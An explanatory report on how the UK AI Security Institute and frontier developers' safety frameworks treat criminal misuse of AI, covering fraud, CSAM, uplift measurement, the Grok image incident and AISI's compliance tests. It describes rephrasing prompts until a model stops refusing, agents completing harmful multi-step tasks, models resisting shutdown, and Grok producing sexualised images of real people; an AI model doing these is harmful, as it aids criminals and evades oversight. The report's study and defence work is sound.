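# How government AI institutes model fraud, impersonation, child abuse imagery and other criminal uses of AI

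## Criminal misuse, threat models and government AI institutes

Criminal misuse is the use of AI systems to support or commit crime. The phrase comes from *Our Research Agenda*, which lists the risks studied by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. The agenda has separate headings for cyber attacks and for science that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so criminal misuse mostly covers older and more familiar crimes such as fraud, identity theft and the impersonation of a boss or a relative. AISI also names child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images and video made with AI, as an area it has begun to explore.

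These crimes are common now. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) puts the yearly cost of romance fraud in the UK at £106 million, the average loss to CEO fraud, where a criminal poses as an executive and orders a payment, at more than £10,000, and identity fraud at 59% of reported fraud cases. In the United States, the FBI logged over 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million, according to *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026). That is about $40,000 a complaint, which would ruin many households but is far too small to make national news. A biological attack could kill a great many people in one event, whereas fraud does its damage case by case, so it is hard to say at what point the total becomes a catastrophe.

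The evidence also differs, because there are no case files on an AI-assisted pandemic, and anyone assessing that risk has to rely on laboratory trials and expert judgement. Police forces, courts, banks and child-protection charities hold many files on fraud and abuse, but these are less informative about AI's role in the crime. Mai and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely include which model an offender used or how existing defences performed against it.

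### What AISI is

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state research body, in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The argument for creating it was that most testing of advanced models happened inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that some tests need secret knowledge only a government has. The harmful uses it first planned to test included cybercrime, disinformation and help with weapons, but not ordinary fraud. In 2025 the technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute and, in a statement to the UK Parliament, counted protecting citizens from crime among the principles behind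 British AI policy.

The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026 abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the parent department of the AI Security Institute (AISI), and divided its work among other ministries. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, though the institute's website still names the old department. Online safety went to the culture department, so the officials responsible for harmful material online now work in a different ministry from the people who test AI models.

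AISI has no legal power to see unreleased models, so it depends on developers agreeing to show them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In autumn 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days. That November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when a company's safety assessment and the government's disagree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

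### Threat models and crime scripts

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help them. AISI's staff also call this a "risk model". A usable one specifies the actor's skill level and goal, lists every step, and identifies the bottleneck, which is the hardest step to get past. It also marks the points where an AI model could help and estimates the resulting harm. The choice of actor matters because a step that stops an amateur may be routine for a gang. Mai and colleagues wrote three versions of each of their fraud scenarios, one for a lone offender with little technical skill, one for a lone offender who can program, and one for an organised group.

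The steps come from criminology, where a crime script breaks an offence into successive stages, from preparation to escape, so that investigators can study each one and look for a place to block it. Derek Cornish introduced the method in 1994. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) illustrates it with a ten-stage suburban burglary that starts with a van and tools and ends with the disposal of the goods. The paper identifies two stages, choosing a house and the theft itself, as places to intervene.

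Leclerc and Morgenthaler then reviewed 19 studies that had scripted online frauds and related crimes. In most of the scripts, offenders communicate with a victim, recruit enablers (outsiders such as a corrupt bank employee or a hired programmer), and use money mules (people whose bank accounts carry the stolen money and so hide where it went). A chatbot has an obvious use in communicating with victims, but a much less obvious one in recruiting enablers and using mules, which depend on finding people willing to take part.

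Many of the scripts in the 19 studies covered only a few stages. Leclerc and Morgenthaler want researchers to rebuild scripts from several kinds of data (court files, police reports, victims' statements and ideally interviews with offenders) and keep them up to date. But even a complete, current script records only what offenders have done. A threat model adds a forecast of what they would do with a new tool, and that forecast is the part most likely to be wrong.

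In an invented example, a man sends small firms invoices for work that nobody did, hoping a busy bookkeeper will pay. He has to choose the firms, learn enough about each to make the bill plausible, write the invoice and a covering message, answer any queries, receive the money in an account that can't be traced to him, and move it on. He sends 100 invoices a month for £400 each, and five firms pay, so he makes £2,000. His borrowed account can take ten payments before the bank freezes it.

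With a chatbot, he writes more convincing messages, so eight firms pay instead of five and he makes £3,200. He then automates the work and sends 1,000 invoices. At the same rate 80 firms would pay a total of £32,000, but the bank freezes his account after the tenth payment, leaving him with £4,000 for the month. AI helped him a great deal with the writing, but his takings are now limited by the bank account, which AI did not help with. An analyst who looked only at the writing would have estimated his takings at eight times the true figure, and might have spent the whole budget on measures aimed at chatbots when it would have been better to act at the bank.

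### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word can also refer neutrally to any improvement in performance, but that safety researchers mostly ask whether the gain creates or worsens a risk.

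How much an AI helps a criminal depends on what the criminal could do without it. A chatbot's explanation of invoice fraud is less alarming if a bank's page of warnings to customers gives the same explanation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes testing three conditions: people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The people working alone can still use search engines and reference material, because otherwise the baseline would be too low and the AI would look more useful than it is. The AI-only condition shows whether the human added anything or the model did nearly all the work by itself.

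*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes uplift as poorly defined and hard to measure, and recommends recording success at several points in a task instead of using one final score. Access to a model can also set people back. Some volunteers in the study who had AI help received false details about the equipment and became thoroughly confused.

Crime is also hard to study because researchers cannot ask volunteers to defraud real firms and measure how much they take, so they have to use a substitute. Mai and colleagues used a second AI model to score how far each answer went beyond what a web search would probably give, on a scale they had developed with experts' help. But offenders can use more than web search. AISI's agenda therefore uses a higher baseline, what is possible with "internet or darkweb use". The dark web is the part of the internet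 that people reach through anonymising software, and some offenders trade tools and advice there. The uplift from AI is probably smaller against that baseline. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found that low-skilled offenders got little out of AI coding assistants compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation.

### New offenders, faster offenders, more victims

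AI could let people commit crimes they could not have committed before, make skilled offenders faster, or let one offender reach many more victims, as the invoice fraudster did when he went from 100 firms to 1,000. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly divides risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Its models of nine cyber attack scenarios showed uplift in seven, with no single factor responsible for most of it, but the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

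Some direct evidence on fraud and everyday cybercrime gives little support to the fear that AI will create many new offenders. Hughes and colleagues drew on more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels, and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Newcomers learn from other offenders and value their company as much as their knowledge, and a chatbot does not replace that company. Skilled offenders used AI mostly for the same routine programming tasks as other programmers. The clearest disruption was in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams.

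Sundriyal and colleagues sorted 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, into a chain of six stages. Generative AI had spread quickly through communities that discuss hacking tools, stolen data and fraud techniques, but hardly at all through those concerned with forged identities, banks and money laundering. Of the users, 71.6% posted in a single stage and only 8.8% in three or more. Someone who gets AI help with one stage still needs other people for the rest.

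Both studies measure forum discussion, and a money launderer who uses AI has no particular reason to mention it there. Hughes and colleagues also exclude organised crime groups and states, which have more money to spend on new tools. The Dread data end in January 2026, so they do not cover models released later that year. The finding that AI mainly helps existing offenders and large automated schemes is therefore a reasonable starting point for a threat model, but it needs regular checking.

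What offenders can do also depends on which models they can get. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has retrained not to refuse requests. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. However, Hughes and colleagues found that offenders mostly used mainstream commercial products, and saw encouraging signs that the safeguards on those products were limiting the harm.

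## How developers' safety frameworks leave ordinary crime out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. All five frameworks cover weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and most also cover hacking and AI systems that escape human control. None has a separate category for fraud, impersonation or child sexual abuse material.

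### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the risks the company considers most serious. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this document. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the top danger level for hacking. On 1 September the company was still using the 2025 text, and its *Path to Astra* placed the model at that top level. The other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced it in May, the company said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the gravest risks.

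The other four companies revised their frameworks in 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. That month, Meta replaced its earlier policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as it explained in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

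| Framework | Risk categories | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Governance | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
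| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems; no figure |
| Google | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Harm "at severe scale"; no figure in the capability levels |
| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" |
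| xAI | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Severe or systemic harm" |

The cyber categories cover some crime. A thief who breaks into thousands of accounts to steal identities is hacking, and safeguards against hacking may stop him. The harmful manipulation category comes closer to ordinary fraud, since a romance scam works by changing what someone believes and then what they do with their money. Google sets its threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI gives influence operations and election interference as its examples, which suggests that its staff were thinking more about politics than theft. This category, which might cover fraud, is also the least developed, since both companies call their work on it exploratory and OpenAI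 has so far estimated the probability and severity of harm only for its other three categories.

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the highest risk level for persuasion if its output could persuade almost anyone to act. Such a model would be highly effective for fraud. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that it did not meet the definition of severe harm. It left persuasion to its rules for model behaviour, a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi agreed that society has to do part of the work against persuasion but found OpenAI's reason for the removal wholly unconvincing.

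OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adds small crimes together in one place, its entry on autonomous replication and adaptation. This is one of the framework's "research categories", risks that OpenAI studies but that do not yet meet its criteria for close tracking. It covers a model's ability to survive, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". Thousands of small frauds by a self-sustaining AI could count under this category, but there is no equivalent category for the same frauds committed by people using chatbots.

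The companies explain only briefly how they arrived at their lists. Google attributes its choice to "early research", and reviewers of an earlier version for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no formal method behind it. According to the same review, Meta began with catastrophic outcomes, traced their possible causes, and picked out the threat scenarios that might be sufficient to produce them. This method includes fraud only if someone first describes a catastrophe made up of frauds. OpenAI takes advice from academics, independent experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but does not name police forces, banks or child-protection charities among its advisers.

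Legislation has since made the choice harder to change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers draw on company frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Companies now also base their frameworks on regulation. xAI takes its four risk domains from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet the same code, has the same four. A company that added fraud would be going beyond both the law and its competitors' frameworks.

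### How the thresholds exclude dispersed harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to "hundreds of billions of dollars". The company says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much lower bar. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". xAI (2025) quoted this definition in the previous version of its framework.

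Suppose that AI-assisted investment scams take £8,000 from each of 200,000 people. The victims lose £1.6 billion in total, or about $2 billion, which is twice the Californian threshold. But that threshold applies to a single incident, and each theft has its own victim, messages and bank transfer and comes to about $10,000. The scams would count only if a single incident took that sum from 100,000 people. OpenAI's definition has no single-incident rule, but the £1.6 billion is too small to meet it. Even $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, would require about 20 million victims at £8,000 each, close to a third of the UK's population.

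Recorded losses are smaller than those in the example. At the yearly cost that Mai and colleagues cite, romance fraud in the UK would take about seven years to reach $1 billion. The FBI's 2025 total for AI-enabled fraud would fall just short of $1 billion even if all US complaints were counted together as one incident. Many victims never complain, so the true US total may well be above $1 billion, but that would make no difference under a rule about single incidents.

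OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it passes several tests in addition to size. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

Fraud has a plausible path, and Mai and colleagues have shown that researchers can at least score a model's help with it. It is less clearly new, because criminals were emptying bank accounts by deception long before 2021. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of offender, so a lone amateur who ran as many scams as a call centre might qualify. The last test, that the harm be sudden or beyond remedy, is the hardest for fraud to pass, because losses build up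 over months and banks can refund some of the money and block later payments. This reasoning is fair for a national total, but it poorly describes the harm to a pensioner who never gets her savings back.

SB 53 also limits which model conduct counts. Under the definition that xAI quotes, expert-level help to a human criminal counts only if the crime involves a CBRN weapon. The law also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Finally, it covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense", if a person did it.

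Theft by false pretence means getting someone's property by lying to them, which describes a great deal of fraud. The clause therefore does cover some fraud, but only where the AI acts alone. The invoice fraudster in the earlier example chooses the firms and sends out the bills, so he is supervising his chatbot and his takings would not count, however large. If he instead started an AI agent once and left it to find victims, talk to them and collect the money by itself, that could be a catastrophic risk under the law, provided the losses passed $1 billion and a court accepted the whole run as a single incident. The definition does not settle whether 200,000 thefts by one unsupervised agent are one incident or 200,000, and whether the law applies to large-scale fraud depends on the answer.

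OpenAI's governance framework repeats the clause but omits the words about false pretence. It lists autonomous conduct that would amount to extortion or theft under loss of control, which is an odd category for the most likely case, an agent that cheats people because its owner told it to. That agent is still under its owner's control, and tests for deception or resistance to shutdown would probably not reveal how good it was at cheating.

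### Usage policies, bans and threat reports

The developers also point to safety work outside these frameworks. OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many harms below the severity threshold. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for its customers, and to its research on AI's effects on society. Google says its framework complements a larger set of responsibility and safety practices.

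Before release, developers train models to refuse criminal requests. xAI calls this its "basic refusal policy" and applies it to requests that show clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. Once a model is in use, automated classifiers can flag suspicious conversations, and staff can review them and close accounts. OpenAI's governance framework lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the company's tools after launch.

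Refusals are weak against fraud because the offender doesn't have to reveal what he is doing. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether the invoice is real or fake. Monitoring is more likely to catch fraud, since an account that sends 1,000 such reminders for a company with no customers looks strange even if each message looks innocent. Developers therefore have good reason to put much of their effort against fraud into the period after release.

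Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is different because the material is itself illegal, and no innocent explanation makes it lawful to keep. American law also requires online services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they find it. This binding duty comes from criminal law rather than from developers' safety frameworks.

Some developers also publish threat reports, in which their investigators describe groups they have caught and banned. The investigators can see what a suspect asked the model, in what order and over how many weeks, which police forces and academics rarely can. A detailed case is good evidence that a particular kind of misuse happens, but poor evidence of how common it is, because the reports omit accounts that escaped detection and all private use of open-weight models. A rise in the number of cases may mean only that the company has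 improved its detection. Developers also usually cannot tell from a conversation whether the victim paid, because the bank holds that information.

### Whether the frameworks should stay narrow

Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, rather than expand to cover every obligation the company has. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly wants to reserve its most rigorous governance for the most critical threats. This reasoning has some merit, because few people test models for help with biological weapons, and a framework with thirty categories might leave them less time for the one that could kill millions.

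A more practical argument is that safety frameworks do not suit fraud because they depend on capability thresholds. The company tests a model before release and applies stricter safeguards if the model can do some dangerous thing. That makes sense for biological weapons, because many models could not give a novice much help and a later one might. But any model that can write a good business letter can write a fraudulent one. Models would have passed a threshold set at that level years ago, and every later model would exceed it. OpenAI makes a related point about manipulation, where it thinks monitoring after release will often do more good than testing before it.

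How quickly a harm develops also matters. Google argues against very costly measures to protect a highly manipulative model from theft, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could mount defences. The same is true of most fraud, since banks can delay payments and police can warn the public. There may be no time for comparable measures after the release of a pathogen.

A risk outside the framework gets no threshold, so the company has not promised to stop at any point. The Astra case shows how much a threshold can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. No amount of fraud would have obliged the company to take these steps. xAI's earlier framework set an even plainer threshold, under which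 the company would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A company could easily set a similar limit for scam scripts, and outsiders could check it.

A usage policy gives outsiders much less basis for holding a company to account. It tells customers what they may not do, but the company decides how hard to look for violations. If the company moved half of its fraud investigators to other work, it might not break any public promise, and outsiders might not find out.

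However, these frameworks are less binding than this contrast suggests. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can take into account that a competitor's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. Adding fraud to these frameworks would not guarantee much protection. The main benefit would be that companies had to publish more about fraud risks. Anthropic, for example, promises regular risk reports and aims to have outside experts review them.

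Google's 2026 revision also weakens the claim that a framework must be narrow to work. In April, Google added "tracked capability levels", a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe, with proportionate safeguards. The tier so far covers CBRN weapons, machine-learning research and misalignment, and the company says it may add others. The design would allow a lower tier for fraud. The threshold could be the ability to run a whole scam without help, from choosing the victims to moving the money, which a company could test before release. The ability to write a convincing message is no longer informative enough to serve as the threshold. The case for a threshold is much stronger for agents that can act over weeks with little supervision than for chatbots that only produce text, where the developers have the better argument.

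### The Grok images of early 2026

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X, which has the same owner as xAI, got xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Most of the people were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of the pictures publicly on X, and women who found altered images of themselves were among those who reported the problem. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation into X in January. The company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

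The xAI framework in force was only days old, dated 30 December 2025. Its two main categories were malicious use and loss of control. The extra safeguards applied to requests that might lead to large-scale violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks on infrastructure, and the filters on user inputs and Grok's outputs targeted weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. A request to undress a stranger in a photograph was covered, at most, by the basic refusal policy. The company's acceptance thresholds concerned dangerous biology and chemistry and the model's rate of dishonest answers.

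xAI also presented Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage. Most people use AI in private, the company explained, so outsiders are less able to report abuse than they are on a social network. Grok, by contrast, answered in public, where xAI was "observing and rapidly responding to the presentation of risks" of the kinds in its framework. The images appeared in exactly that setting. They were not among those kinds of risk, though, so the company could have followed its framework faithfully and still had no instruction to look for them.

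SB 53 would not have covered the sexualised images. A user asked for each one, so the model was not acting unsupervised or evading control, and no weapon was involved. The number of victims is irrelevant because the law covers only certain kinds of conduct. If one agent defrauded 200,000 people, there might at least be a legal argument about what counts as an incident, but there would be none over sexualised images of a million people.

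By June 2026 xAI had rewritten the framework around the four domains in the EU's code, which do not include sexual imagery. A few of the changes could matter in a similar case. The company now counts fundamental rights among the interests its risks may affect, says it may re-evaluate a model after a serious incident, and allows for giving consumers fewer features than business customers. It also says it may identify other risks, which leaves the decision about abusive images to xAI. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies across six areas of safety practice, lowered xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade.

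Outsiders could at least see what Grok was producing. Someone who uses a chatbot to scam a bookkeeper or a lonely widower does it in private, and the evidence is in the developer's records and on the victim's phone.

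## The UK institute's crime programme and its first tests

Fraud and child sexual abuse entered AISI's remit in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a government press release of 14 February, lists both crimes alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. The government also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, and ministers were already planning to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for that purpose.

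Kyle said at the time that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is fair for weapons and cyber attacks, but the tests the institute planned in 2023 did not include ordinary fraud, and it had no crime team until this announcement.

Kyle also said the institute's work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department dealt with. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected to the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). But Kyle promised that AISI would test models from any country, "open or closed". A crime team needs that freedom because an offender refused by one chatbot can try an uncensored model instead.

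In June 2025 Mai, a member of the new team, advertised for colleagues in *Research Scientist / Engineer opportunity in UK AISI's Criminal Misuse team* (Mai, 2025). Mai named Christopher Summerfield as the team's leader and listed its subjects as fraud, radicalisation and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money, information or access). AISI then had about 70 technical staff in total.

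### Whether fraud and abuse imagery meet AISI's criteria

The AI Security Institute published its research agenda in May 2025. The agenda lists criminal misuse as one of six risk areas and describes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as an "emerging area". The institute's three main considerations in choosing what to study are whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it especially worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver remedies. The agenda sets no figures for these and does not require a risk to meet all three.

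The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) estimates that individuals in England and Wales suffered over 4 million frauds in the year to September 2025, which was 45% of all crime in the national crime survey. It puts the cost to the economy and society at £14.4 billion or more in 2023–24. Few frauds cause large individual losses. In the year to March 2024, 74% of frauds involved a financial loss, and in 3% of those the victim lost £10,000 or more, which is about one fraud in 45, or some 75,000 incidents. Victims are also harmed in ways other than financial loss. In a recent survey, 92% reported emotional or mental health symptoms, and the distress does not always match the amount lost.

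The Home Office also treats fraud as a national security threat, partly because gangs sometimes use the proceeds to fund terrorism or hostile states' activities. So fraud meets the first criterion, although the total for England and Wales, about $18 billion, is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. That total is also a poor guide to how much harm AI has added, because it covers all fraud, most of which may have involved no AI.

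Fraud fits the second criterion less well. In AISI's February 2026 study of text models, newer and larger models were not consistently more helpful for fraud. The case for calling fraud a frontier risk therefore depends on abilities the study did not cover, such as holding a live conversation in someone else's voice or running a scam for weeks without supervision.

CSAM meets the first criterion because it severely harms each child. Like fraud, it has difficulty meeting the second, since the tools that ministers wanted to ban are specialised image generators, which need not be near the frontier. It has the strongest case of all on the third, because making these images is a crime, and only the state can give researchers legal permission to test whether a model will produce them.

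The argument for a government body is more mixed for fraud. AISI can work with police and intelligence officers and can test competing companies' models in the same way. But banks and telephone companies control many of the points where someone could stop a fraud. The government's main project for working with them is the £31 million Online Crime Centre, led by the Home Office and the National Crime Agency (NCA), Britain's agency against organised crime. It was due to start work in April 2026, pooling data from police, intelligence agencies and companies so that they can block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites. AISI's distinctive contribution is its knowledge of the models, which the centre would otherwise have to get from their developers.

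### From a list of crimes to a list of remedies

The team begins with risk modelling. According to AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, published in mid-2025, staff first ask what AI can do for criminals now and what it will be able to do later. They choose areas of crime, then look within each for the critical stages where AI could make an offender more successful, and for places where it could speed up the work, automate it or extend it to more victims. Officials from the Home Office, the police and the security agencies help write the scenarios, which concern harm to people in the UK.

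The agenda also includes a plan to break each model into its "load bearing activities", the parts the crime depends on. In the earlier invoice example, the bank account is one of them, so an analyst would know to watch for AI that helps criminals open accounts or recruit account holders.

AISI is watching three capabilities in particular. The first is generating realistic audio, images and video, including during live exchanges with a victim. The second is planning and reasoning, which a criminal could combine with web search to design a scheme and adapt it when something goes wrong. The third is acting autonomously, which could allow AI agents to keep a large criminal operation going without a person in charge. The invoice fraudster would then no longer be limited by having to answer every bookkeeper's queries himself.

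AISI is also concerned about consumer apps for editing and generating images. Companies build these apps on existing models, and they compress some models to run entirely on a phone, where the developer cannot monitor for suspicious use. AISI planned to test such apps so that it could respond quickly to new releases. This does not fit well with the preference for risks from the most advanced AI, because a model that can run on a phone is usually much weaker than the leading ones, but it makes sense if the aim is to find out what criminals will use.

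The team then does technical research, testing models before and after release. In some tests, known as red-teaming, experts in particular crimes act as offenders. Automated questions reveal only the weaknesses their writers thought of, whereas a fraud investigator can follow up a half-useful answer and notice an approach nobody had anticipated. AISI uses the experts' findings to write better automated tests.

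The team also studies usage data, the records of what people ask AI systems to do. By mid-2025 it had built software to search anonymised, openly available records for signs of misuse and of attempts to get round safeguards. Open records are a weak substitute for the developers' own, because people who know that a conversation may become public have a good reason not to plan a crime in it, and an open dataset may not show whether the same person returned the next day with a follow-up. Under the agenda, the team planned to analyse usage data with developers and the police, which would give AISI evidence much closer to what the companies' investigators see.

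Proposals for action are the least developed part of the programme. AISI tells developers where their refusal training has gaps, and it planned to share its findings across government so that police forces could decide where to put their resources. It also planned to study how to spot malicious users from their behaviour. Beyond this, staff wrote in 2025 only that they were exploring possible changes to models and to how companies deploy them, and building evidence for later decisions.

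### The first compliance test

The AI Security Institute's agenda briefly describes the team's first published test, which measures whether a model complies with criminal requests or refuses them. Staff worked with other parts of government to write questions asking for technical help with crime. Some were explicitly harmful, such as one asking how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Others were "dual use", meaning an honest person might also ask them.

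Staff then repeated or reworded the questions to make a much larger set and put it to various models. A separate language model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI interprets a high proportion of substantial answers as a sign that the tested model is inclined to help with crime and that its refusal training is weak. The agenda contains no scores and does not name the models.

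Rewording is useful because a model may refuse a question in one form and answer it in another, but it makes the overall score harder to interpret. Suppose the team rewords each of 50 questions 20 ways, for 1,000 prompts in total, and a model gives substantial answers to 50 of them, a score of 5%. If those answers include one for every original question, an offender who keeps rephrasing can get help with anything on the list. If they all come from three questions, he can get help with only those three, and the developer knows what to fix. The results for each question matter more than the average because two models with the same score can need very different repairs.

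Dual-use questions are harder to score. A newly hired auditor might ask how embezzlers avoid detection, and refusing her would make a model less useful without making it much safer. If the test counts every substantial answer as a failure, a model that refuses both auditors and embezzlers gets the best possible score. AISI says it wants models to deny requests for support in criminal activity more universally, which is a sound rule for the explicit questions. For the dual-use ones, a developer would also need to know how many honest people the model refused.

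The grading also adds some uncertainty, because the model that does it can score a long, vague answer as if it were substantial. In mid-2025, AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable automated graders are.

AISI acknowledges that these early tests covered only text, measured only compliance and asked a single question at a time. Text-only tests leave out cloned voices and fake video, and therefore the first of the capabilities that AISI is watching. Testing compliance measures whether a model is willing to help, not how valuable its help is. A model that repeats the advice on a bank's warning page gets a worse score than one that refuses nearly everything but occasionally gives an offender information they could not have found themselves. The tests therefore can't measure uplift, which is what the agenda set out to assess.

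The restriction to single questions matters because few crimes involve only one request. A fraudster can build a scheme over several exchanges, each of which may look innocent. Mai and colleagues point out that many misuse tests share this weakness, since they check only how a model responds to one fixed prompt.

In the February 2026 study, Mai and colleagues removed two of the three limits by using long conversations and scoring how useful the answers were, but they still tested only text. In the agenda, AISI also promised behavioural studies that would compare people attempting long tasks with an AI model to people using web search. Such studies would measure uplift more directly than any score given to a model's answers. AISI's blog shows no such study for fraud.

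The institute's safeguards team had already begun testing AI agents as well as chatbots. Its AgentHarm test measures whether agents refuse harmful tasks that take several steps. Leading models carried out these tasks surprisingly often, even when nobody had tried to bypass their safeguards. AISI now uses the test on new models before release.

### What the Turing Institute and the Home Office added

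In March 2025, while AISI was setting up its team, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025). The report found that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage, but that there was widespread evidence of a substantial acceleration, especially in financial crime, CSAM, phishing and romance scams. The researchers wanted AISI to make fraud an immediate priority in its misuse testing, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025).

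The government had named fraud as one of AISI's concerns six weeks earlier, so the recommendation was mainly about which crimes to tackle first and how urgently. But about five weeks after the recommendation, AISI said in its agenda that it was uncertain which crimes AI was most likely to scale up. Its first detailed public study of criminal misuse was still about fraud, and came out 11 months after the Turing report.

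The report's evidence came from four months of consultation and interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. These people see cases that never reach a forum or a newspaper. They may also notice AI cases more than ordinary ones, and some work for bodies that would gain from a larger budget. Hughes and colleagues, working from criminals' own posts, found much less change in who could commit cybercrime. Both accounts can be right if AI mostly helps existing offenders do more. This fits the UKAuthority summary, which attributes the acceleration to criminal groups using AI to automate their work and increase its volume.

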